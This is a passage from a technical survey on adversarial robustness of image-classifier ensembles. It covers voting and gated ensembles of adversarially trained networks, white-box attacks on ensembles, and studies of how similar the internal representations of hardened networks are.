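A controlled test of different generators would keep the architecture, data and training loss the same, vary only the generator, and run a strong white-box attack on the finished ensemble. Few such experiments exist, and each of the closest ones lacks part of this design.

Song, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *MAT*, varied only the size of the perturbation. They trained copies of a small MNIST network on FGSM examples with limits of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and found that each copy did best against attacks of roughly the size it had trained on. Their "parallel" method therefore trains one copy per size and combines the copies by a weighted vote. On four image datasets, it improved accuracy under attack more than training one network on all the sizes together. But all the test attacks were FGSM examples made on another network. Networks trained on FGSM can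 do well on such examples and still have almost no robustness to PGD, so the result is weak evidence about iterative attacks.

*Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) trains an ensemble of detectors for malicious Android apps, assigning each member its own attack. The attacks vary in algorithm and norm, and include PGD under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. One further member trains on unmodified apps. The training loss also has a term for attacks on the whole ensemble, so the method combines separate and joint hardening.

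The most informative experiment varies the whole training method. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combines CIFAR-10 networks trained with several versions of adversarial training. The three main versions are standard PGD training; TRADES, whose loss has separate terms for clean accuracy and robustness; and MART, which modifies TRADES to account for whether the network labels an example correctly. Alone, these networks had 46.94%, 54.08% and 54.86% accuracy, respectively, under a version of AutoAttack.

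Summing the logits of three TRADES networks raised robust accuracy to 56.4%, and three MART networks reached 55.7%. Summing one PGD, one TRADES and one MART network gave only 51.9%, less than TRADES or MART alone. On the images that the attack produced, TRADES was right 65.5% of the time and MART 66.8%, but the PGD-trained network was right only 48.8% of the time, and its wrong logits were large enough to outweigh those of the other two.

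Devvrit and colleagues therefore switched to a majority vote, in which each member counts equally regardless of its confidence. A vote has no useful gradient, so they needed their own attack. Each step of the attack is a gradient step against one member, chosen from those that still classify the input correctly because it gives the true class the lowest probability. The next table compares this attack with the usual shortcut of attacking the summed logits. Both use AutoAttack's gradient-based components.

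| Members of the vote | Accuracy, attack on summed logits | Accuracy, attack on the weakest member |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES | 58.85% | 54.9% |
| Two TRADES, one PGD | 64.95% | 56.03% |
| One PGD, one MART, one TRADES | 65.22% | 57.32% |

The shortcut overstated the robustness of the mixed votes by eight or nine points, and would have made variety look far more valuable than it is. Variety still helped under the stronger attack. Replacing a TRADES network with a PGD-trained one that was seven points weaker raised the vote's accuracy by about one point, and using three training methods added about another point. The mixed vote beat its best member by 2.5 points. It beat the plain sum of three TRADES networks by less than one point, although the two were measured under different attacks.

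Smaller changes to the training method had less effect. Devvrit and colleagues kept two TRADES networks and lowered the third's weight on the robustness term from 4 to 1. The third network's accuracy fell by about three points, while the accuracy of the vote rose by 0.7 points. Three TRADES networks with the original weight were already within half a point of the best result. Among the 35 possible trios drawn from seven training methods, the best had 59.84% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for its best member. Without that member, the best trio had 59.2% and the best single network 54.86%.

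To test whether variety was the cause, Devvrit and colleagues attacked pairs of networks separately and measured the angle between the two perturbations. The average cosine was 0.485 for two TRADES networks, 0.365 for a TRADES and a MART network, and 0.20 for a TRADES and a PGD-trained network. They take this as support for using different losses. But the average cosine for two PGD-trained networks was only 0.24, so their perturbations differed almost as much as those of the TRADES and PGD-trained pair. In the first round of tests, voting among three PGD-trained networks also gained about five points over a single one, compared with about three for TRADES and for MART. Dissimilar perturbations therefore seem to go with larger gains, but combining different training methods is only one way to get such perturbations.

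### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three members each fail on a share $q$ of the attacked inputs. If their failures are independent, the majority fails with probability

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3$$

The first term covers cases where exactly two members fail, and the second covers cases where all three do. For $q=0.4$, the vote fails with probability $0.288+0.064=0.352$. If the failures always coincide, the vote fails on 40% of inputs, just as each member does, so full independence lowers the failure rate by 4.8 percentage points.

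At $q=0.5$ the formula gives 0.5, so a vote of independent models fails as often as a single model. Above 0.5, the vote fails more often than its members. The single hardened network of Grefenstette and colleagues failed on 56% of images, and a vote of three such networks with independent failures would fail on 59%. Each of the four members of their jointly hardened ensemble also failed more than half the time, but the ensemble worked because it averaged their probabilities.

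A vote can also fail less often than it would if its members failed independently. With $q=0.4$, all three members might fail together on 10% of inputs and each fail alone on a different 30%, so the vote would fail on only 10%. If the failures always came in pairs, the vote would fail on 60%. The vote's failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 60%, even when we know how often each member fails and that the members disagree.

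*Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an early proposal for voting ensembles, repeats the classic advice that members should make different errors and be better than random guessing. The second condition is too weak under attack. Random guessing is right 10% of the time in a ten-class problem, but a member with that accuracy under attack will usually make the vote less accurate. A correct minority can win only if the wrong votes are split among several classes, and undefended networks fooled by the same adversarial example tend to choose the same wrong class.

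With more members the benefit of independence grows. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove two bounds on how often a majority fails. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that come within a small tolerance of the best one on the training objective. Take an odd number $k$ of models from such a set, and an attack that fools each of them with probability at most $p<\tfrac12$. Let $S_k$ be the number of models fooled by a given attacked input. If the failures are independent, then

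$$\Pr\big(S_k\ge k/2\big)\ \le\ \big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^k$$

The proof uses a Chernoff bound, the standard way to show that a sum of independent variables rarely strays far from its mean. The right-hand side shrinks exponentially with $k$, at a rate that depends on $p$. For $p=0.1$ the base is 0.6, and the bound for eleven models is 0.4%. For $p=0.4$, which is more typical of hardened CIFAR-10 networks, the base is 0.98. The bound for three models is then 94%, although the true figure is at most 35.2%, and it takes 45 models to bring the bound below the 40% of a single model.

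The second theorem allows some dependence. If no two models' failures have a correlation above $\rho$ in absolute value, then for $k>2$

$$\Pr\big(S_k\ge k/2\big)\ \le\ \frac{v}{v+\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2},\qquad v=p(1-p)\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

Here $v$ is an upper limit on the variance of the share of models that the attack fools. This bound no longer goes to zero as the ensemble grows. For $p=0.4$ and $\rho=0.1$, it approaches 71%, and it can fall below 40% only if $\rho$ is less than about 0.03. For $p=0.1$ and the same $\rho=0.1$, it approaches about 5%. The theorems therefore give the strongest guarantees for models that an attack seldom fools individually.

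### One perturbation against all the members

Both theorems hold for any attack that causes failures satisfying their assumptions. An attack designed against one member alone might meet this condition. A white-box attack on the ensemble will not, because the attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the members fail together.

If a given perturbation of an image has a 10% chance of fooling each of three ensemble members, independently, it has only a 2.8% chance of fooling at least two of them. But an attacker with access to the members can try many perturbations before choosing one. With 100 unrelated perturbations to try, the chance that at least one fools the majority is $1-0.972^{100}$, or about 94%, even though the members fail independently on each perturbation.

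Robust accuracy measures whether any perturbation fools a member when the attacker targets that member alone. Two members may both be vulnerable on the same image even if no single perturbation fools both. A vote can fail only on images where at least two of the three members are individually vulnerable, so if these vulnerabilities were independent, their rates would set an upper limit on how often the vote fails. In practice, some images are probably hard for every member because they all learn from the same data.

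The failure rates reported by Devvrit and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often at least two of the PGD, MART and TRADES networks are vulnerable on the same image. This would happen on 47.0% of images if the vulnerabilities were independent, and on 45.9% if they overlapped as much as possible. The vote failed less often, on 42.7% of images, so much of its benefit probably came from images on which two networks were vulnerable to different perturbations. The attack may also have missed some shared perturbations.

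For linear classifiers, we can calculate how much harder it is to find a shared perturbation. Hsu and colleagues consider an ℓ2 perturbation of length $\eta$ aimed at a classifier with weight vector $w_1$. If a second classifier has weights $w_2$ of unit length, at an angle $\varphi$ to $w_1$, the perturbation reduces its margin by $\eta\cos\varphi$. The margin is the output multiplied by the true label, $+1$ or $-1$, so a negative margin is an error. At a right angle the reduction is zero, so the attack does not transfer.

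An attacker who knows both classifiers would aim between them. If $w_1$ also has unit length, a perturbation along the bisector reduces both margins by

$$\eta\cos(\varphi/2)$$

For perpendicular classifiers this is $0.71\,\eta$. The attack on the first classifier had no effect on the second, but an attack on both does 71% of the maximum damage to each. To do the full damage to both, the attacker needs a perturbation only 1.41 times as long, or $\sqrt M$ times as long for $M$ mutually perpendicular classifiers. Deep networks are not linear, but the example shows how an ensemble's members can resist attacks transferred from one another and still add only modestly to its robustness.

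Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may target several models at once, but argue that this is difficult in practice because such attacks require a lot of computation and may not exist for a diverse enough selection of models. Most of their experiments use sparse decision trees, small models that make a few yes-or-no splits, and their main proposal is to switch to another model once someone detects an attack. Computation is much less of an obstacle to attacking a neural-network ensemble, since an attacker can get all the gradients with one backward pass per member. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) accordingly assumes an attacker who has full access to every member and knows how the ensemble combines them.

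The same reasoning applies to ensembles of other defences. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations of weak defences, adapting each attack to the whole combination. They found adversarial examples for every image they tried, and used the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation to measure how hard the attack was.

The first combination, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's outputs on an image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. On MNIST, the perturbations needed to evade it were 23% larger than those needed to defeat colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were smaller for the combination (0.60) than for colour reduction alone (0.95), which suggests that the attack on the single component was far from optimal.

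The second ensemble combined a general MNIST classifier with specialists that each covered some of the digits, in the hope that no perturbation could fool them all. He et al. made all the classifiers that could output the target digit agree on it by attacking the sum of their losses. The average perturbation was 81% larger than for a single classifier.

The third ensemble combined three detectors of adversarial examples that different teams had designed independently. On CIFAR-10, the length of the perturbation needed rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still imperceptible. Transfer between detectors partly explains why the increase was not larger. Examples made to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third at least 92% of the time, so the third added little. In the other direction the rate was about 20%. These components were not hardened classifiers,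 and some had no real robustness. Still, in all three cases, the variety that the designers relied on made the attack somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

### Members hardened against different norms

The clearest reason to expect hardened models to have different weaknesses is that they were trained against perturbations in different norms. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that robustness to one type of perturbation does not always carry over to another and can even reduce robustness to the other. Combining such models also has a different purpose, which is to withstand an attacker who may use any of the norms. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) measures this with both the average accuracy across perturbation types and the accuracy on their union, which counts an image as correct only if the model withstands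 every attack on it. An undefended MNIST network in that paper had an average accuracy of 7.0% and a union accuracy of zero.

Majority voting is a poor way to combine specialists, models that were each hardened against one type of attack. If an ensemble has one member each for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, the two members that were not trained against a given attack can outvote the one that was. Ensembles of specialists therefore usually include a method for choosing which member to trust.

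*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines separately hardened models with a gate, an extra network that weights each member according to the input. The ensemble has one member for clean images, two hardened under ℓ2 and two under ℓ∞, with a smaller and a larger limit for each norm. After training the members separately, Xu and colleagues train the gate and the last layer of every member together on attacks against the whole system, so the members are not entirely separate. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with limits of 1.0 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The MAX and MSD methods train a single network against both norms.

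| Model | Clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 specialist | 80.73% | 47.97% | 39.29% |
| ℓ∞ specialist | 81.28% | 35.57% | 48.01% |
| Gated ensemble | 81.75% | 48.75% | 41.95% |
| Single network, MAX | 69.96% | 44.13% | 42.43% |
| Single network, MSD | 76.21% | 43.92% | 42.83% |

Each specialist is 9 to 12 points less accurate than the other when the attack uses the other's norm. The gated ensemble matches the ℓ2 specialist on ℓ2 attacks but is six points worse than the ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ∞ attacks. Xu and colleagues do not report accuracy on the union of the two attacks, but it cannot exceed the lower of the two robust figures, which is 41.95% for the ensemble and slightly higher for both single networks. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer the ensemble against an attacker who can choose the norm. The ensemble's advantage is on clean images, where it is 5.5 points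 ahead of MSD and almost 12 ahead of MAX. Adding members for simulated fog and snow lowered its accuracy by another one to two points under each attack.

The single networks come from solving one min–max problem over all the norms. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), the attacker in the inner problem may choose the norm as well as the perturbation:

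$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p\in\mathcal S}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Each norm $p$ in the collection $\mathcal S$ has its own perturbation limit $\varepsilon_p$. A network trained on attacks under all these norms usually does worse against each attack than a network trained on that attack alone.

Separately hardened models can also be combined by routing each input to a single specialist. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) first classify the type of perturbation and then use only the model hardened against that type. An attacker has to either mislead the first classifier or defeat the specialist with the type of perturbation it was hardened against, and they prove for a simplified problem that these two aims conflict. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their system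 beat earlier defences by more than five points on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This gain is slightly larger than that of Xu and colleagues' gated ensemble over the single networks under either attack, but it depends on how well the attacks in the evaluation handled both stages at once.

Other researchers combine the specialists' parameters. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) retrains an ℓ∞-hardened network for ℓ1, looks for a path of robust networks between the original and retrained networks, and makes an ensemble of networks chosen along that path. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues take a weighted average of the specialists' parameters, which leaves a single network to run at test time. This requires the specialists to be fine-tuned from the same hardened network,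 so that their parameters correspond.

By changing how much each specialist contributed to the average, Croce and colleagues could trade robustness to one norm for robustness to another without further training. Some averages were more robust to a norm than that norm's own specialist. On CIFAR-10, the average with the highest accuracy on the union of all three norms combined the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 specialists and left out the ℓ2 specialist. It reached 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for a single network trained on the strongest of the three attacks for each image.

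## How similar the representations of hardened models are

Combining separately hardened networks raised robust accuracy by only a few points over a single hardened network. One possible reason is that hardening pushes networks towards the same internal solution, which would leave an ensemble little variety to use. Researchers test this by comparing the networks' representations. A network's representation of an image is the list of activations the image produces in one layer, usually the penultimate one, which feeds the classifying layer.

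Claims about this similarity vary a lot in strength. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), Haydn Jones and three co-authors conclude that hardened networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. This is the modified universality hypothesis; the original made the same claim about all networks trained for a given task. Read strictly, the modified version implies that one hardened network could stand in for any other, so an ensemble of them would be pointless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of AI models, describes a weaker kind of universality, in which networks learn the same algorithms but encode them in different representations. An even weaker claim is that two hardened networks resemble each other more than two undefended ones do, at least on some inputs.

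### Linear CKA and its faults

Two networks have no reason to arrange their neurons in the same order, so comparing them neuron by neuron does not work. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the most popular measure, compares how activations vary across many images. Let $R$ and $R'$ hold the two networks' activations on the same $n$ images, with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean,

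$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\,\|R'^\top R'\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $R'^\top R$ is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other. The denominator scales the score to lie between 0 and 1. Two networks score high if pairs of images with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. Reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant leaves the score unchanged.

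A score is hard to interpret on its own because unrelated representations do not score zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected score of two independent representations grows with the ratio of neurons to images. If each network has $d$ uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the expected score on $n$ images is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 512 neurons, the width of a ResNet-18's penultimate layer, this is 0.34 on 1,000 images and 0.05 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the expected score. Gröger and colleagues estimate the scores expected by chance by repeatedly shuffling the order of the images for one network, then correct for them. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so the bias can be reduced but never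 removed.

Shared architecture alone can also produce a high similarity score. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

CKA can also miss differences that matter. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes a test that deletes principal components, the main directions along which activations vary. The test then checks whether a similarity measure tracks how well a simple classifier can use what remains. CKA did poorly on this test, while another measure, the Procrustes distance, did well.

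Some of these problems matter less when the question is whether similarity rises with robustness. Hardening does not change the number of neurons, so the chance score can produce such a trend only if hardening changes how many directions the activations vary in.

### Features that a network uses and features that occur together

CKA on ordinary images can also rate two networks as very similar when they rely on different features that usually appear together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a neuron in one network fires when an image contains cat ears, and a neuron in the other fires when it contains a cat's tail. Most photographs of cats show both and most other photographs show neither, so the two neurons fire on mostly the same images, and CKA gives the networks a high similarity score. An ensemble of the two might still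 be quite diverse, since a perturbation that hides the ears could leave the tail unaffected.

Representation inversion separates such features by constructing images that contain only what one network uses:

1. Pick a target image $t$, such as a cat, and a seed image from a different class, such as a toucan.
2. Run the target through the network and record its penultimate activations $f(t)$.
3. Starting from the seed, change the pixels $x$ by gradient descent to reduce $\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2/\|f(t)\|_2$. The network's weights stay fixed.
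4. Keep the version whose activations came closest to the target's.
5. Repeat this for many pairs, run the resulting images through both networks, and compute the similarity on these images.

Inverting the cat through the tail network gives a toucan with a cat's tail. Adding ears would not bring the activations any closer to the target's, so gradient descent adds none. This image does not activate the ear network's ear neuron, so the apparent similarity disappears. The starting image matters because many images produce nearly the same activations, including the original photograph, which has ears. Gradient descent from the toucan tends to end at an image that is still a toucan in every respect the network ignores. The ensemble method DVERGE trains its members on images made in a similar way.

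Hardening strongly affects what an inverted image looks like. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, show examples in which inversion through an undefended network leaves the seed looking almost unchanged. Much like an adversarial example, the result looks like one image but produces the activations of another. Inversion through a hardened network adds visible parts of the target, such as a fish's fins and texture but not its dark background. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) had already reported this contrast.

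### Similarity on inverted images

Jones compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between pairs was 0.67 on ordinary validation images but much lower on inverted images, so co-occurring features had explained much of the apparent similarity. As hardening made a network more robust, the network became more similar to networks of every other architecture, regardless of how robust those were.

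Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a closely related test at the same time. They take a batch of images $X$ and a reference network $m_1$, start from random noise, and search for a batch $X'$ that gives nearly the same activations in $m_1$. Then they run both batches through a second network $m_2$ and compute

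$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2\mid m_1)=\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\,m_2(X')\big)$$

averaged over several batches. A high score means that changes which leave the first network's representation alone also leave the second's alone. In other words, the two networks share invariances. The score depends on which network is the reference.

Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights, and hardened some of them with PGD under an ℓ2 limit of 1.0. Cells with two figures show the results with each network as the reference in turn.

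| Pair | CKA, ordinary images | STIR | STIR, worst case | Same prediction on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two undefended | 0.967 | 0.562, 0.605 | 0.064, 0.085 | 34.7%, 52.1% |
| Two hardened | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.078, 0.096 | 89.1%, 90.1% |
| One of each, hardened reference | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 | 55.5% |
| One of each, undefended reference | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 | 14.0% |

On ordinary images, the hardened pair was slightly less similar than the undefended pair. It was much more similar only on inverted images. The search that produces these images starts from noise, so they lie far outside the perturbation limit used in training. The two hardened networks therefore share much more than the resistance to small changes that both were trained to have.

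A less interesting explanation for such results is that inverted images from hardened networks contain more recognisable content, and perhaps any network would respond to that content in the normal way. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* provides some independent evidence for this. In its experiments, people tried to recognise images that produced the same activations in a network as a natural image. They succeeded significantly more often when the network was hardened, although images matched to late layers remained hard to recognise. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect.

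This can't fully explain the third row of the table, where the undefended network scored only 0.509 with a hardened reference. A second hardened network scored over 0.93 on images made in the same way. If the inverted images were simply easier, the undefended network should have done well on them too. Hardened networks therefore seem to share something that undefended networks lack.

The worst-case column comes from a search that still keeps the reference network's activations close to those of the original image, but also pushes the other network's activations as far away as possible. Scores near zero show that even two hardened networks of the same design do not compute the same function. However, the search does not limit the size of the perturbation, so it does not show that the two networks would disagree under the small changes available to an attacker.

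In undefended networks, later layers shared fewer invariances than early ones, whereas in hardened networks all layers shared them to a similarly high degree. Hardening also increased the sharing between networks trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and between networks with different architectures. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, were closer to each other than to networks of an older design. Even a weakly hardened network shared many invariances with a more robust one. Nanda and colleagues compared a network hardened with ten attack steps, which had 51.5% robust accuracy, with one hardened with a single step, which had 34.6%. The pair scored 0.93 with the more robust network as the reference and 0.86 with the other.

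The training loss made a bigger difference. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, all with similar clean and robust accuracy. Pairs trained with different losses had shared-invariance (STIR) scores of only around 0.5 across layers, although TRADES and standard adversarial training were closer to each other than either was to MART. Two networks trained with the standard loss had scored above 0.9, so random variation in training cannot explain the gap. Devvrit and colleagues combined the same three methods in their mixed vote, which was more robust than a vote of three TRADES networks. Different losses can give an ensemble's members different invariances, but STIR alone does not predict how much robustness that adds.

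### Layers and norms

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare every pair of layers in wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ordinary ResNets on two small subsets of ImageNet. They found little similarity between hardened and undefended networks, even with the same architecture and data, which agrees with the 0.536 that Nanda and colleagues measured. Within a single hardened network, distant layers resembled each other far more than in an undefended one, whose layers fall into distinct blocks. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as the layers being less specialised. This comparison within one network does not show whether two hardened networks resemble each other.

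Their comparison of norms is more relevant to ensembles. They hardened networks against ℓ2 perturbations, ℓ∞ perturbations, artificial snow, noise patterns and distortions from image compression. The layers of an ℓ2-hardened and an ℓ∞-hardened network were about as similar as those of two networks hardened against the same norm. But networks hardened against different norms can behave quite differently under attack, as the specialists of Xu and colleagues did. A high CKA between two ensemble members therefore does not guarantee that they have the same weaknesses.

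Cianfarani and colleagues also ran the adversarial examples of one hardened network through hardened networks of other widths. The networks' representations were very similar in the early layers and diverged towards the final layers. Undefended networks showed the same pattern.

### Stitching two hardened networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's representation. The experimenter takes the layers of a network $f$ up to layer $i$ and the layers of a network $g$ after layer $j$, and freezes both parts. A small affine layer $T$, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant, joins them:

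$$h=g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}$$

Training updates only $T$. If the stitched network $h$ performs about as well as the originals, $g$ can use $f$'s representation after a simple adjustment.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched two hardened ResNet-18 networks from RobustBench at each of eight positions. They used CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. When they trained the affine layer $T$ on clean images, the stitched networks kept their clean accuracy but lost their robustness if the join was in the first half of the network. The same loss occurred when they stitched a hardened network to itself, where the two representations are identical, so it is not evidence that the representations are incompatible. Training on clean images had made $T$ trade robustness for accuracy.

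They then trained $T$ adversarially, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,L\big(h(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on attacked images. This time the stitched network preserved both clean and robust accuracy. The results were practically the same with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$.

Success near the output is weak evidence, however, because almost any network's layers work there. The last layers of an undefended network could replace those of a hardened one without loss of robustness. Even the last layers of a network trained on photographs of house numbers could replace those of a CIFAR-10 network, as long as $T$ was trained on the CIFAR-10 task. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers have already grouped the images by class, so the final layers perform the same task in any ten-class problem.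 The middle layers are a better test. Two hardened networks were compatible there, but joining a hardened network to an undefended one reduced robustness.

Compatibility is a weaker property than relying on the same features. If $f$ detects cat ears robustly and $g$ uses a signal from a cat-tail detector, $T$ could pass $g$ the ear signal in place of the tail signal. The stitched network would classify cats correctly and resist attacks as well as $f$'s ear detector does. Two ensemble members could therefore pass the stitching test and still fail on different perturbations. The study was also small, with two hardened networks in the main experiments, though each experiment ran three times.

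### Other measures, datasets and predictions

Most of the evidence so far depends on CKA, and Jones and co-authors tested their hypothesis only on ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues varied both the measure and the data. They compared penultimate layers with linear CKA and three other measures, all of which ignore rotation, reflection, shifts and overall scale:

- **Procrustes similarity** rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. The distance that remains is $\min_Q\|RQ-R'\|_F$, where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections. Klabunde and colleagues scale both matrices to unit norm and convert the distance to a similarity by subtracting it from 2 and halving the result.
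- **Jaccard similarity** looks only at neighbours. For each image, it takes the ten images with the most similar activations in each network and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If the lists share five images, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
- **Representation topology divergence** compares the shape of the two clouds of points, such as their clusters and loops. It has no fixed scale, so it can show a trend but not an absolute level of similarity.

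The experiments used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet-1k (the usual thousand-class ImageNet), four on ImageNet-100 (a hundred-class subset), and seven on CIFAR-10. All but the undefended networks had PGD training under an ℓ2 limit, from 0.25 to 3 on the two ImageNet datasets and from 0.25 to 1 on CIFAR-10. Each comparison paired two architectures hardened on the same data at the same limit. Each network in a pair produced one set of inverted images.

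Similarity on inverted images rose with robustness on all three datasets. This supports the central finding of Jones and co-authors and shows that it does not depend on CKA. The inversions may not be quite equivalent, since Jones's published code takes 2,000 gradient steps per image, while Klabunde and colleagues describe only three.

On ordinary images, similarity rose with robustness on every measure for ImageNet-1k, but for ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10 only the Jaccard scores had a statistically significant correlation with robustness. Representations were still fairly similar in absolute terms on ImageNet-100, but not on CIFAR-10.

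Differences in training quality may explain part of the CIFAR-10 result. At the largest limit, clean accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 86.1% across architectures, so some pairs matched a good network with a poor one. ImageNet-100 didn't have this problem, but its four architectures give only six pairs at each limit, which makes a trend harder to detect. Nanda and colleagues' ResNet-18 pairs also showed no increase in CKA on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. These pairs scored above 0.93 with and without hardening, which suggests that a shared architecture contributes a lot to similarity on this dataset.

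Klabunde and colleagues next compared predictions. As robustness rose, the networks agreed less often on how to classify ordinary images, although hardened networks that were universal in the strict sense should assign the same class to nearly every image. The predicted probabilities did not converge either, and pairs of networks varied more in how closely their probabilities matched. Agreement on inverted images did increase with robustness.

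The fall in agreement is hard to interpret because hardening also makes networks less accurate. On ImageNet-1k, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 drops from 75.8% without hardening to 62.8% at the largest limit. Two networks that are each right on 75.8% of images must agree on at least 51.6%. At 62.8% accuracy, the minimum is 25.7%, and two networks that are both wrong about an image can still disagree, because there are 999 wrong classes. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement rises relative to the range that the networks' accuracies allow, though they consider the bottom of that range unrealistic. Observed agreement was also well below the maximum, so lower accuracy did not force the networks to disagree as much as they did. The predictions therefore rule out strict universality, but they do not show that hardened networks make more independent mistakes. They were also made on clean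 images, whereas an ensemble's robustness depends on whether its members agree on attacked ones.

### Where the predictions diverge

On ImageNet-1k, representations became more similar while predictions agreed less. Klabunde and colleagues used their most robust ImageNet-1k networks to test one possible explanation, that the average combines similar representations for images on which two networks agree with different ones for images on which they disagree. Contrary to this explanation, CKA and the two other global measures were higher for images on which the networks disagreed. Jaccard similarity was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

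The remaining possible source of disagreement is the final layer. If two representations differ only by a rotation, so that $R'=RQ$, a classifier with weights $W$ on the first makes the same predictions as one with weights $Q^\top W$ on the second. Matching representations therefore make identical predictions possible, but each network still has to learn the matching weights. Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layers of the hardened networks with new linear layers and trained only these for 30 passes through ImageNet-1k. The retrained networks agreed more than the original hardened networks and more than undefended ones, except in pairs that included the retrained ResNet-18, which performed poorly.

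Agreement rose even though the retrained networks were less accurate on clean images, which usually reduces agreement. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the layers below the final one settle so late in the original training that the final layer has little time to converge. Another possible cause is that the new final layers trained on standard images, while each original one had trained on attacks against its own network. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Either way, part of the difference between hardened networks is in the final layer, and a short retraining can remove much of that part. Retraining also made the networks somewhat less robust.

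### How far the claim holds

No work from 2026 appears to repeat these comparisons directly. In the closest study, *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small hardened networks and three undefended ones on 1,000 MNIST images. They measured how far each network's representations move under attack, not how similar two networks' representations are. The hardened networks differed in the single-step attack used in training. FGSM training gave the smallest movement and ℓ∞ training the largest. However, the ℓ∞ attack was very weak, lowering an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM at the same nominal limit. Some of the difference in movement may therefore reflect the strength of the training attack.

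Recent work on CKA bears more directly on the ImageNet-1k trend. Gröger and colleagues re-examined claims that vision and language models converge as they grow. When they corrected for chance, most of the trend in global measures such as CKA disappeared, while the overlap between neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match among many layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question. Klabunde and colleagues avoid that dispute because they compared only penultimate layers. Their measure of neighbour overlap, Jaccard similarity, was the only measure that correlated significantly with robustness on ordinary images from all three datasets. Nobody seems to have applied the correction to hardened networks.

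The claim that hardened networks have more similar representations than standard networks do is well supported for inverted images. Three groups independently found this for convolutional networks, on datasets from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1k. For ordinary images, it holds consistently only on ImageNet-1k. The stronger claim that all hardened networks learn the same representation is wrong, since they differ in their predictions and, when their training losses differ, in their invariances. The most similar pairs share an architecture and training method and differ only in their random starting weights, and ensembles are usually built from such networks.

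## Why hardened models share features and failures

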